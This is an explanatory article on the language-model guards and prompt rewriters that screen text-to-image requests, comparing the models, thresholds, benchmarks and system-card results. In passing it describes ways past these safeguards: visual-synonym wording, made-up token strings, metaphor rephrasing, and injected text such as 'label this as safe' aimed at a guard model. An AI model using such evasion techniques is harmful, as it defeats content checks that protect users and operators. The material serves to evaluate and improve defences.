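# Language models that guard or rewrite unsafe prompts before generation, and how the choice of model changes safety

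## The layer between the user's request and the generator

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. In many systems, a language model checks the user's prompt before it reaches the generator, and may refuse the request or replace the prompt with other text. Developers added this step for two reasons. Generators trained on large collections of web images can produce sexual, violent or hateful pictures, and operators want to stop these before they are made. Generators also work better with long, specific prompts than with the few words many people type, so a language model can improve the results by adding the missing detail. Where one language model does both jobs, the safety of the picture depends partly on which model it is and how the operator has instructed it.

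### One request, start to finish

A full pipeline has four parts. The guard is a model that labels a prompt safe or unsafe. The rewriter is a language model that replaces the user's prompt with another. The generator makes an image from the prompt it receives. The image check accepts or rejects the result, using a classifier or a vision-language model (a language model that also takes pictures as input). Researchers call the language model inside a guard or rewriter its backbone, though papers on images also use the word for the generator.

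Suppose a user asks for "a wounded soldier in a pool of blood, war photograph". The guard labels the request unsafe under the operator's policy on gore. This operator prefers rewriting to refusal, so the rewriter receives the prompt with an instruction to keep the subject and remove the gore. It returns something like "an exhausted soldier resting against a ruined wall, dust in the air, black-and-white war photograph". The generator draws an image from the new prompt, and the image check looks for blood, because a generator can add it even when the prompt doesn't mention it. If the check detects none, the user gets the picture.

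Real systems leave parts out or change the order. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a documentation page for the Azure cloud service, describes a system that revises the prompt before applying the content filter. Other systems have no separate guard and instead instruct the rewriter to clean up whatever looks unsafe.

An operator can pass an unsafe prompt, block it or rewrite it. Passing it adds no delay and leaves the user's words intact, but all remaining protection depends on the generator's own training and the image check. The same happens by accident when a guard mislabels an unsafe prompt as safe. Blocking ensures that the request produces no image, but it also stops harmless requests that look bad to the guard, such as a medical illustrator's, and a determined user who sees a refusal knows to try other words. Rewriting still gives the user a picture, though perhaps not the one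 they wanted. It takes an extra model call and protects only as far as the rewriter removes the harm, and some prompt enhancers make prompts more toxic.

### Why a rewriter is often there already

Prompt enhancement means rewriting a prompt to get a better or more detailed image, whether or not safety is a goal. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (Boogu Team, 2026), the technical report on a family of open image models, describes it as common practice among open-source generators. One example starts with a short request for a poster of Newton's laws of motion. The rewriter expanded it into a full specification with a chalkboard background, three sections, an illustration for each law and the labels on the arrows, and the generator produced a far more coherent poster from this than from the original request.

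Once a prompt rewriter is running, developers can add safety as another instruction. The Boogu rewriter works out indirect descriptions, states how many objects a scene contains, specifies the exact wording of any text in the picture, and sanitises unsafe requests before they reach the generator. The Boogu Team calls this an interpretable first line of moderation. It is interpretable because an engineer can read the prompt before and after rewriting, while a safety measure in the generator's weights is harder to inspect.

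The team also wants the rewriter to translate intent and leave clear prompts essentially alone, so that rewriting "can only help and never hurt". The method doesn't guarantee this, because a language model still has to judge which prompts are clear. The goal also doesn't carry over to safety, because the rewriter must not leave a clear and explicit request for gore unchanged.

The team's measurements show that making a prompt safer can conflict with following the user's request. The team compared images made with and without rewriting in head-to-head votes and computed an advantage score, (wins + ties) / (losses + ties), so a value above 1 means that rewriting helped. For unsafe prompts the score fell below 1, which the team attributes to sanitising, since a picture without the unsafe content matches the literal request less well. Tuning a rewriter on such votes alone would therefore train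 it to stop removing unsafe content.

Larger backbones generally gave larger quality gains, although a 122-billion-parameter model did worse than a 27-billion-parameter one. The team suspects the larger model's mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network handles each word. The team also warns that generators learn from captions of different styles, so a rewriter that suits one generator can give another the wrong kind of text and make its images worse. This matters for any experiment in which researchers swap one component.

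### DALL·E 3 and what followed it

The best-documented early case is DALL·E 3, which no longer runs on Azure. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI's document on the system's risks and safeguards, describes ChatGPT as the layer between users and the image generator. Users talked to ChatGPT, which wrote the prompts and could refuse to write one. Classifiers screened the messages between user and chatbot, blocklists caught particular terms, and further classifiers inspected the finished images. ChatGPT also rewrote prompts to fit OpenAI's guidelines by removing the names of public figures, describing brands generically and giving people specific attributes. For example, it changed a request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii to a request for "a political leader" doing so.

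OpenAI had a good reason to use so many layers. Testers found that they could get unsafe images from early versions by using what the company calls visual synonyms, harmless words that stand for unsafe visual content. For example, "red liquid" produces much the same picture as "blood". A guard that checks only the wording could therefore approve a prompt that puts the wounded soldier from the example above in a pool of red liquid. Only a rewriter that infers the intended picture, or a check on the finished image, could catch the problem.

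It is harder to tell how much each layer contributed. OpenAI ran 500 prompts from its trial users that were highly likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a public figure. The rest, a little over a third, produced images without one, but the results don't show how often this was because a rewrite had removed a name and how often the generator had drawn nobody recognisable.

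The card reports two drawbacks of rewriting. Early versions of ChatGPT added human details where none belonged, so a prompt about tiny potato kings ruling over potato farms came out with a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman among the potato citizens. Rewriting also added delay. OpenAI tried having a second language model revise ChatGPT's prompts, and scored the results on how well they followed its guidelines for describing people. With tuned instructions and no second model, the score was 64.0. Adding GPT-4 as the second model raised it to 75.3, and adding a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older model, raised it to 77.1. OpenAI still launched the 64.0 configuration because of the trade-off between latency, performance and user experience. These scores measure bias and variety rather than harmful content, but they are an early sign that a weaker model trained for the job can outperform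 a stronger one.

OpenAI's later system cards focus mainly on blocking, with one exception in the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026). The product has an instant mode and a thinking mode, in which the system reasons and uses tools before it generates an image. OpenAI tested both modes with prompts written to provoke images that violate its policies, and an automated grader judged the results.

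| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that violate policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of these that the prompt check catches | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share of these that the image check catches | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share of these that at least one check catches | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating images that both checks miss | 27 | 58 |
| The same, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

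OpenAI attributes the drop from 22.0% to 6.7% to training, saying that the thinking model learned to transform adversarial requests into safe ones. It is unclear from the card whether the model does this by writing a new prompt that someone could inspect. Thinking mode produced violating images less than a third as often, but surprisingly, the final share in the last row is almost the same, because the checks caught a smaller proportion of them. Presumably the requests that survive the transformation are well disguised, so the prompt check also struggles to catch them. The transformation therefore changed the final figure little in this product. In a system with weak checks or none, users would see most of the reduction.

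OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes language models that check each request against policy and refuse violations, followed by a reasoning model that monitors the inputs and the finished image. It does not mention a rewriting step. When the main model was tested on adversarial prompts, 77.0% ended in a safe image, the system blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended in an unsafe image that a user would have seen. The previous version, Images 2.0, let through 1.64% on the same test, but the difference was not statistically significant. Outcomes varied greatly by subject. The system blocked 89.1% of sexual prompts and only 10.4% ended in a safe image, while 90.4% of political prompts ended in a safe image. These results do not show whether the images were safe because of the generator's training, a change to the prompt, or a prompt that was never very dangerous.

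OpenAI has since released another version. *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026) puts usage of the company's image tools at 4 billion images a week. The failure rate in these tests can't be applied directly to that volume, because ordinary users send far fewer adversarial prompts than the tests contain, but with so many images even rare failures are numerous.

### The complaint about hidden rewriting

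Unlike a refusal, a rewrite can be invisible to the user, and this drew criticism as soon as DALL·E 3 appeared. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* described the arrangement as stealth moderation. *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”* (Salvaggio, 2023) made a fuller argument, comparing the practice to shadow bans on social media, where users can keep posting but the platform hides their posts from everyone else. With shadow prompting, users can type anything, but their words never reach the image generator.

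Salvaggio considered some rewriting benign or even helpful, such as swapping a living artist's name for a general description of a style. He worried about who decides what is acceptable and who can check those decisions. One of the instructions for DALL·E 3 told the language model not to create imagery "that would be offensive", and he asked who would be offended. Hidden rewriting also hinders research. If the system quietly adds words to diversify the people in a picture, an outsider who tests the generator for bias is unknowingly measuring the rewriter as well. Salvaggio conceded that secrecy has one advantage, since users who do not know about the rewrite cannot adapt to it. He still wanted companies to disclose when they rewrite prompts, to use covert rewriting sparingly, and to give independent researchers access.

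An interface can make prompt rewriting partly visible by returning the revised prompt. On Azure, DALL·E 3 did so in a field called `revised_prompt`. In Microsoft's example, a six-word request for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline came back as a paragraph with a sunset, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and Mount Rainier. Developers could read the change but could not switch it off or customise it. The field contains only the new wording, not the reason for it, and users see it only if the app's developer displays it. Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 on 4 March 2026 and directs customers to the gpt-image series. Its documentation now describes prompt transformation as applying only to deployments that return the field, so a developer has to check the response to find out whether a given model returns the revised prompt.

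### How researchers measure the result

Most experiments on rewriters report an unsafe rate, the share of generated images that detectors flag. Some papers call this the inappropriate percentage (IP). Two common detectors are NudeNet, a neural network that locates exposed body parts, and Q16, a classifier that labels an image as inappropriate or not. Q16 covers violence and other disturbing content as well as nudity. Researchers often run both and count an image as unsafe if either one flags it.

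Guards label prompts, so they need different metrics. The false negative rate is the share of unsafe prompts that a guard lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Lowering one usually raises the other. When unsafe prompts are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are unsafe, a guard with a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 5% catches 90 unsafe prompts but also flags 495 harmless ones, so about 85% of its alarms are wrong. The same arithmetic applies to image checks. The first version of the DALL·E 3 classifier for sexual imagery caught 88.9% of such images on one test set and wrongly flagged 22.3% of the harmless ones. With cleaner training data and some added examples, OpenAI cut the false positive rate to 10.4% and still caught 88.1% of the sexual images.

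The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a prompt, which helps show how a safety system affects the images. CLIP is a model that turns both pictures and texts into lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, often multiplied by 100. For a rewriting system, the interpretation of the score depends heavily on which prompt is used in the calculation. When the score is calculated with the user's original prompt, a successful rewrite of a harmful prompt should lower it, for the same reason that Boogu's advantage score fell below 1. A drop on harmless prompts is a bad sign and may indicate over-editing, which means changing a prompt that needed no change or removing more than safety requires.

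FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images, usually generated pictures and real photographs. An image-recognition network converts every picture into a list of features, and each set is then summarised by the mean μ and the covariance Σ of those features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower value means the two sets are more alike. FID does not measure whether any single picture is good or safe.

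The same few prompt sets turn up again and again:

- I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) holds 4,703 prompts that people wrote for image generators, many of them without a single explicit word.
- CoProV2 pairs harmful prompts, which a language model wrote, with harmless counterparts.
- Unsafe Diffusion, named after the 2023 study that assembled it, covers sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content.
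- COCO is a collection of everyday photographs with captions, and serves as the harmless control, often for CLIP score and FID.

Many I2P prompts produce a harmless picture even on an unprotected generator, which leaves a rewriter less room to lower the unsafe rate. Unsafe rates on I2P are therefore not comparable with those on CoProV2.

The detectors are a weak point because their results do not reliably match people's judgments. When OpenAI built its classifier for DALL·E 3, it first labelled images by whether their prompts looked unsafe, but found that unsafe prompts could produce safe images. It then tried a commercial image detector from Microsoft, found the yes-or-no verdicts unreliable for its purposes, and had 1,024 images checked by hand to set a better threshold. On a set of 64 difficult images, many with only a small offensive area, the first classifier caught 1.6% and the final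 one caught 78.1%.

People also object to things that the fixed categories in safety evaluations leave out. For *Just a strange pic* (2025), 637 annotators rated 1,000 pairs of prompts and images for bias, sexual content and violence, and explained their ratings in 5,372 comments, which revealed these gaps. NudeNet and Q16 cannot account for such objections, so a rewriter can bring the unsafe rate close to zero while the generator still produces pictures that some viewers would call unsafe.

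## How a guard model decides which prompts are unsafe

A guard has less information than an image check because it must judge the prompt before the image is generated. Many current guards are language models that developers have adapted specifically for this task. They take a written policy and the prompt as input and output a label.

### From a written policy to a label

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the format for Meta's first guard of this kind. The input has four parts: a numbered list of forbidden categories with a plain description of each, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, the conversation itself, and the required form of the answer. The model's first line must be either "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories the text violates.

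The team started with Llama 2 7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it, which means training it further on examples of one task. Meta's in-house red team, whose usual job is to provoke failures in models, labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and replies, and the team used three quarters of them for training. To keep the model from memorising what is bad, the team edited the policy in some training examples. It either deleted categories that the text did not violate, or deleted every category that the text did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". For example, a question about buying an illegal gun should pass if the policy given to the model covers only sexual content.

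Whether a guard blocks an image prompt depends heavily on how its policy is worded. Llama Guard's original violence category covers statements that encourage violence or could help someone plan it. The earlier request for "a wounded soldier in a pool of blood, war photograph" does neither, so a literal reading would let it through. The policy for Google's ShieldGemma forbids gratuitous depictions of extreme injury but makes an exception for historical or educational context, which a war photograph may well have. Qwen3Guard, a family of guards from Alibaba's Qwen Team, has a violence category that explicitly includes depictions of violence. An image service that adopts a chatbot's guard also adopts a policy written largely for people seeking information. Of the 13,997 prompts in Llama Guard's dataset, 3,915 concern criminal planning and only 283 concern sexual content.

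### From token probabilities to a score

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Because Llama Guard's verdict is always the first token, developers can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score between 0 and 1.

The ShieldGemma Team at Google (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, gives an explicit formula. Its model answers a question about whether the prompt violates a given rule, so "Yes" means unsafe:

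score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the token's probability, so exp(LL(Yes)) is the probability of "Yes". The team's tests used T = 1 and α = 0, which reduces the formula to the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 for the soldier prompt, "No" 0.30, and irrelevant tokens the remaining 0.10, the score is 0.60 / 0.90, or about 0.67. Setting T to 2 would lower it to 0.59, and setting α to 0.1 with T back at 1 would lower it to 0.64. Both changes move the score towards 0.5, which makes the prediction less confident. ShieldGemma's model answers a separate question for each type of harm, and the highest score becomes the score for the whole prompt.

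The guard compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to flag a prompt. It flags the soldier prompt at a threshold of 0.5 but lets it through at 0.7. A lower threshold catches more unsafe prompts but also flags more harmless ones.

A threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, and a guard that ranks content well can still perform badly at it. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) gives an example from image checks, where thresholds work the same way. It tested OpenAI's moderation tool on generated images that people had already rated. Given a random sexual image and a random non-sexual one, the tool scored the sexual image higher about 92% of the time. At a threshold of 0.5, however, it caught only 30.4% of the sexual images, although 98.2% of the images it flagged were correctly flagged. For self-harm, it ranked the pair correctly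 95% of the time but caught only 14.9% of the images. A lower threshold would have caught many more.

Developers can choose a threshold on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples that they keep out of training and the final test. *PGuard* (2026), a guard for vision-language models, uses this method. ShieldGemma's published results instead use the threshold that gives the best score on each test, which an operator cannot identify from unlabelled prompts.

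*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model that labels prompts "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" and lets the operator decide how to treat the middle label. Strict mode counts controversial prompts as unsafe, while loose mode counts them as safe, so the labels work somewhat like two thresholds. To find controversial examples for training, the team split its data in half and trained two models on one half, giving one a larger share of safe examples and the other a larger share of unsafe examples. Both models then labelled the other half, and the team labelled as controversial any text on which they disagreed. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

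### Learning from examples or reading the rules

Qwen3Guard's training set has more than 1.19 million examples, over 110 times as many as Llama Guard's. Language models wrote many of the Qwen3Guard examples. The Qwen Team paired unsafe prompts with similarly worded harmless ones, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of an unsafe prompt. Larger Qwen models then voted on the labels for unlabelled text. On a sample that people had also labelled, the labels chosen by vote had an F1 score above 0.9.

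F1, the usual measure for guards, combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the guard catches, or 1 minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and many papers multiply it by 100.

A guard trained on examples of one policy is hard to adapt to another. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason before they answer, lists only two of 13 guards as accepting custom risk categories. Llama Guard is not one of them, although Inan and colleagues reported that it worked with new policies without extra training. The two papers may apply different standards. Users can add a new category to Llama Guard's input, but its training covered only six categories.

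OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard for policies that change. Conventional classifiers have to infer a policy from labelled examples, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), whereas this model takes the policy as input along with the text to be judged. It reasons in writing about how the policy applies, then gives a decision. An operator who wants to allow war photography but forbid visible wounds can write that rule and apply it immediately. OpenAI trained the internal tool on which the model is based with reinforcement learning, rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

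In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than the more flexible reasoning model, and that reasoning takes time and computing power. In some areas, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and uses the reasoning model only on the content they flag. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

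A guard of this type also has to process text that an attacker wrote. In one OpenAI test, messages tried to make the model write "access granted" against its instructions. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the general model it was made from. OpenAI ran this test in ordinary chat, so it doesn't measure how often an image prompt containing "label this as safe" would succeed, but the result is a reason for an operator to try such prompts before relying on the guard.

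### Whether a larger backbone catches more

Several developers have built the same kind of guard from language models of different sizes. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters and higher scores are better. ToxicChat is a set of real messages to a chatbot.

| Guard and sizes | Test | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B / 4B / 8B | Seven English prompt sets, F1 | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
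| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B / 4B / 8B | Prompts in 40 languages, F1 | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B / 9B / 27B | OpenAI's moderation set, F1 | 81.2 | 82.1 | 80.5 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B / 9B / 27B | ToxicChat, F1 | 70.4 | 69.4 | 72.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B / 120B | Several policies at once, accuracy | 43.6 | – | 46.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B / 120B | ToxicChat, F1 | 79.9 | – | 79.3 |

In English, larger guard models score only slightly higher than smaller ones, and sometimes lower. Qwen3Guard's largest backbone has 13 times as many parameters as its smallest and scores 1.9 points higher. These averages overstate performance at every size, because the Qwen Team used whichever mode scored better on each test set. With one mode fixed throughout, the published scores average about 85 for the smallest model and 86 for the largest. Size matters more on the 30 less prominent languages in the multilingual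 set, where the strict-mode score rises from 72.2 to 83.9. A service with users around the world therefore has much more reason to use the larger model.

The choice of mode can matter far more than model size. The smallest Qwen3Guard scores 65.1 on ToxicChat in strict mode and 77.7 in loose mode, but on Aegis it scores 90.8 in strict mode and 76.9 in loose mode. According to the Qwen Team, this is because some of the people who labelled these sets let borderline prompts pass, assuming the model would answer them safely, while others flagged anything risky. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which introduces a Chinese guard and test set, compares the modes independently. For one group of harms, switching the 0.6B Qwen3Guard from loose to strict mode raised its F1 from 51.4 to 71.8, and moving to the 4B model in strict mode added another 4.5 points.

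Training also seems to matter more than size. In OpenAI's test with several policies, an answer counts as correct only if every policy's label is right. The 20B model scored 32.1% before OpenAI trained it as a guard and 43.6% afterwards, whereas going from 20B to 120B added only 2.7 points. *UniGuard* (2026) trained Qwen3Guard models to handle safety tasks in unfamiliar formats. The 4B and 8B versions were only marginally better than the 0.6B one, and the paper attributes success on new formats more to the structure of the training signal than to model size.

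Comparisons between families are harder to interpret. In the Qwen Team's English tests, guards with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored from 70.4 (ShieldGemma) to 90.0 (Qwen3Guard, the team's own model). The 12B Llama Guard 4 scored 75.9, below the older 8B Llama Guard 3 at 79.4. The guards differ in training data and policies as well as backbone, so these results don't isolate the effect of choosing a Llama backbone over a Qwen or Gemma one.

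### Keyword lists, text encodings and image prompts

Almost all of these scores come from tests on chat messages. There is much less evidence on how well guards handle image prompts, which usually describe a scene instead of asking a question.

A list of forbidden words is the alternative to a language model that needs the least compute. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, using 6,432 risky image prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open image generator. They made two images per prompt. With no filter, 79.0% of prompts produced at least one risky image. A small text classifier cut this to 17.0%, and the word list cut it to 11.9%.

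That result is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers wrote the list for this benchmark after finding existing lists too narrow. They also had GPT-4o polish the prompts to make their risky meaning clear, which probably left more telltale words in them. The test included no harmless prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. Most of the classifier's weak spots were categories it was not designed to detect. It let through 62.7% of prompts for trademarked logos, for example, but only 1.3% of those for explicit pornography.

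The two filters also fail against different attacks. One attack, MMA, replaces a forbidden word with a made-up string that the generator interprets the same way. It got past the keyword list but did poorly against the classifier. Attacks in which a language model rephrases the request as a metaphor got past the classifier more often.

Other detectors use the generator's own encoding of the prompt. A generator's text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that guide the image, so a made-up string that produces nudity must have an encoding close to that of nudity. Latent Guard, from 2024, compares the encoded prompt with the encodings of a list of forbidden concepts. GuardT2I, from the same year, uses a language model to translate the encoding back into ordinary words, then checks them. *PGuard* calls the equivalent approach for chat models "native", because the guard uses signals inside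 the model it protects, and calls a separate guard "external". A native detector is harder to fool with odd spellings, but it is tied to one encoder, so an operator who changes the generator may have to retrain it. A guard that works on plain text can stay in place.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues show that a text classifier's score for an unsafe prompt depends on what the classifier was built to detect. They had a language model turn news captions into prompts for harmful images and scored the prompts with three classifiers. Detoxify, which detects toxic comments, gave the sexual prompts an average toxicity score of 87% but the gore prompts only 29%. Gore prompts can score low on toxicity because a description of a mutilated body need not insult anyone. A general classifier with "violent" as one of its candidate labels gave the same gore prompts an average of 99%. The study doesn't report how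 many prompts each classifier would have caught at a given threshold.

The study also found that only 49.0% of the hate speech prompts contained a word from a profanity list, even though the language model had explicit instructions to use profanity. Hate speech prompts written more politely would match such a list less often.

Even a correct label on a prompt doesn't reliably predict what the image will show. People who rated 1,500 of the study's images found sexual content in 47.6% of those made from sexual prompts, and violence in 89.2% of those made from gore prompts. Prompts about self-harm produced violent images about 72% of the time, but recognisable self-harm only about 34%. A guard that blocks all these prompts therefore prevents many images that raters would have judged safe or placed in a different category from the one the guard named.

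### What the errors cost

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1% are unsafe. Its guard misses 5% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones.

| | Unsafe prompts | Harmless prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 19,800 | 29,300 |
| Passed | 500 | 970,200 | 970,700 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 32% of the flagged prompts are unsafe. The guard's F1 is about 48 on this service's traffic, but it would be about 96 on a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, even with the same error rates. A guard with a high published score can therefore be wrong about most of the prompts it flags.

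If the service blocks flagged prompts, it rejects about two harmless prompts for every unsafe one. Raising the threshold would block fewer harmless prompts but let more unsafe ones through. Rewriting flagged prompts instead of blocking them makes this trade-off easier to accept, because harmless prompts still produce pictures and only 2.9% of traffic needs the extra model call.

The best threshold for flagging a prompt depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability that a prompt is unsafe, M the harm from letting an unsafe prompt through, and F the harm from flagging a harmless one. Flagging is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + M). With invented values of 100 for a miss and 25 for refusing a harmless user, the best threshold is 0.20. If flagged prompts are rewritten instead, and an unnecessary rewrite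 does only 5 units of harm, the threshold falls to about 0.05, so the guard should flag prompts that are much less likely to be unsafe. This rule assumes that guard scores match real probabilities, so that about a fifth of the prompts scored 0.20 are unsafe. That isn't always true, so an operator would have to check it on labelled prompts.

The calculation also assumes that flagging an unsafe prompt makes it harmless. Blocking does that, at least until the user tries again, but rewriting may not. If the rewriter fails to remove the harm from one in ten of the 9,500 unsafe prompts it receives, 950 reach the generator still unsafe, almost twice as many as the guard missed. Two thirds of the prompts the rewriter receives are harmless, so if it treats them all as unsafe, it will needlessly spoil 19,800 pictures.

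## How an instructed model rewrites an unsafe prompt

An ordinary chat model can rewrite prompts without further training. The operator writes an instruction, called a system prompt, and the model receives it with the user's prompt and returns a rewritten prompt. This makes a rewriter easy to build and quick to change, but the wording of the instruction strongly affects how much harm the rewriter removes and how much of the user's intended picture it keeps.

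Two research systems, VALOR and SPOT, use an instructed model to rewrite unsafe prompts. VALOR sorts prompts by type of risk and gives the model a different instruction for each type. SPOT has the model propose many rewrites and uses a formula to choose among them.

### Detectors that choose the instruction

*Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) introduced VALOR, the Value-Aligned LLM-Overseen Rewriter. Three detectors examine each prompt. If none flags it, the prompt goes to the generator unchanged.

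The word detector looks for exact matches with a list of more than 150 terms. "Blood" is on the list, so the detector flags the earlier request for "a wounded soldier in a pool of blood, war photograph". The list also contains "baby", "teen", "knife", "pills", "recipes" and "tutorial", so the detector also flags a prompt for a baby asleep in a cot.

The meaning detector is meant to catch paraphrases of unsafe phrases. A sentence encoder converts the prompt into a list of numbers, and the detector flags the prompt if the cosine similarity between this list and that of any known unsafe phrase exceeds 0.32. It could therefore flag a prompt describing a soldier whose wound has soaked the ground red, even though the prompt contains no blocked word.

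The social-norm detector looks for harmless elements that become offensive in combination. Zhao and colleagues give the example of pole dancing, which may be acceptable at a party but not in a session of congress. They drew up a list of sensitive places and a list of inappropriate acts, and the detector flags a prompt that is close in meaning to an entry on each. The lists are broad enough that it might flag a birthday party on a children's ward, because the places include hospitals, schools and libraries, and the acts include "party", "selling products" and "making jokes". How often it flags harmless prompts like this depends on the similarity threshold, which the paper describes only as context-dependent.

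Zhao and colleagues removed the detectors one at a time and tested the system on 412 prompts they had compiled to test social norms, about 63% of which were unsafe. The complete system missed 11.2% of the unsafe prompts. It missed 16.6% without the meaning detector, 13.5% without the word list, and 12.7% without the social-norm detector. The social-norm detector therefore caught only about four more of the 259 unsafe prompts, even though the test set was designed for it.

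Even these differences may be partly noise. Removing the social-norm detector raised the false positive rate from 6.5% to 8.5%, a difference of about three prompts. If one detector is enough to flag a prompt, removing a detector should never add flags. Elsewhere in the paper, the same combination of language model and generator has a false positive rate of 0.0%.

### When the generator draws what the prompt forbids

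A prompt with a harmless meaning can still lead an image generator to produce an unsafe image. For example, given the prompt "Naked running is forbidden", a generator may draw a naked runner, because it draws the things a prompt mentions and has no good way to draw a prohibition.

In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) measured this problem on a large scale with everyday objects. They paired prompts such as "a desk without a lamp" with positive versions, generated an image from each, and used automated detectors to score how strongly the lamp appeared. The difference between the two scores would be 1 for a generator that always drew the lamp when asked and always omitted it when told to, and 0 for one that ignored the word "without". Three open generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, averaged 0.038 or less.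 GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image reached about 0.09.

The scores are so low partly because the detectors often scored the object weakly even in images that were supposed to contain it. The clearest failures, where the object appeared strongly in both images, made up 8–19% of the pairs, depending on the generator. In another 9–25%, the object was partly suppressed.

A rewriter that changes "in a pool of blood" to "with no blood" still gives the generator the word "blood", and the generator may draw it anyway. A better rewrite describes what should be in the scene instead, such as dust or a ruined wall.

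VALOR looks for prohibitions with a dependency parser, a program that identifies how the words in a sentence relate. In "naked running is forbidden", the parser identifies "forbidden" as the main word and "running" as its subject. If a word of prohibition applies to something on a list of unsafe acts and objects, VALOR sends the prompt to the language model with an instruction to describe a prohibition sign. The sign should have a neutral background, bold text and a crossed-out symbol, and should not depict the forbidden activity.

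The parser may not have made this decision in the experiments. The preprint's appendix lists the step as classification by a language model, which labels the intention good, bad or unknown. The measured accuracy also changes with the language model, which would be strange if a parser alone made the decision. The step runs only on prompts that one of the three detectors has already flagged. The example reaches this step because "naked" is a blocked word, but a prohibition in milder language might not.

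### Three instructions and a change of style

For most unsafe prompts, VALOR gives the language model a general instruction to remove sexual content, violence, gore, horror, hate, self-harm and illegal activity, and never to write words such as "nude", "blood" or "zombie". The model should instead use respectful, neutral language and "artistic expressions or fantasy metaphors". In the wounded soldier example, this would remove the blood, but if the model used a fantasy metaphor, the user might not get the war photograph they wanted.

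The milder instruction for social norms is to identify the setting, consider what behaviour is appropriate there, and suggest a different setting or activity that keeps the creative idea. For example, the model might move the pole dancers from congress to a dance studio.

A prompt can trigger several detectors, so the order of the instructions matters. In Zhao and colleagues' pseudocode, a prohibition takes priority, then a violation of social norms, and the general instruction applies only when neither is present. A prompt for a murder in a cathedral could therefore receive the social-norm instruction, which has no list of forbidden words and doesn't mention gore. The model would then have to infer that it should remove the blood.

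After the rewrite, the generator makes an image and a safety checker inspects it. If the image fails, VALOR adds a suffix such as "in artistic illustration style, with safe and respectful composition" to the rewritten prompt and generates a new image. The suffix changes the style but not the subject, so it preserves the user's idea but may not help much if the subject itself is unsafe. The pseudocode allows only one regeneration. It then returns the second image and records whether it passed, so the user receives that image even if it also fails.

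In Zhao and colleagues' own tests with Stable Diffusion 1.4, VALOR increased the share of safe images from 67.9% to 92.7% on the sexual prompts in I2P. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the rewriter, the average time per prompt rose from 1.8 to about 2.6 seconds.

The CLIP score on the same prompts also rose, from 26.70 to 27.69. A successful rewrite should lower the score against the original prompt, so the researchers presumably scored the images against the rewritten prompts. If so, the score shows that the generator followed the rewrite, but it is weak evidence of whether the rewrite kept what the user wanted.

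### Searching for the nearest safe prompt

VALOR rewrites an unsafe prompt once. *SPOT* (Selective Prompt Projection; Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) treats rewriting as a search for the safe prompt closest to the user's original.

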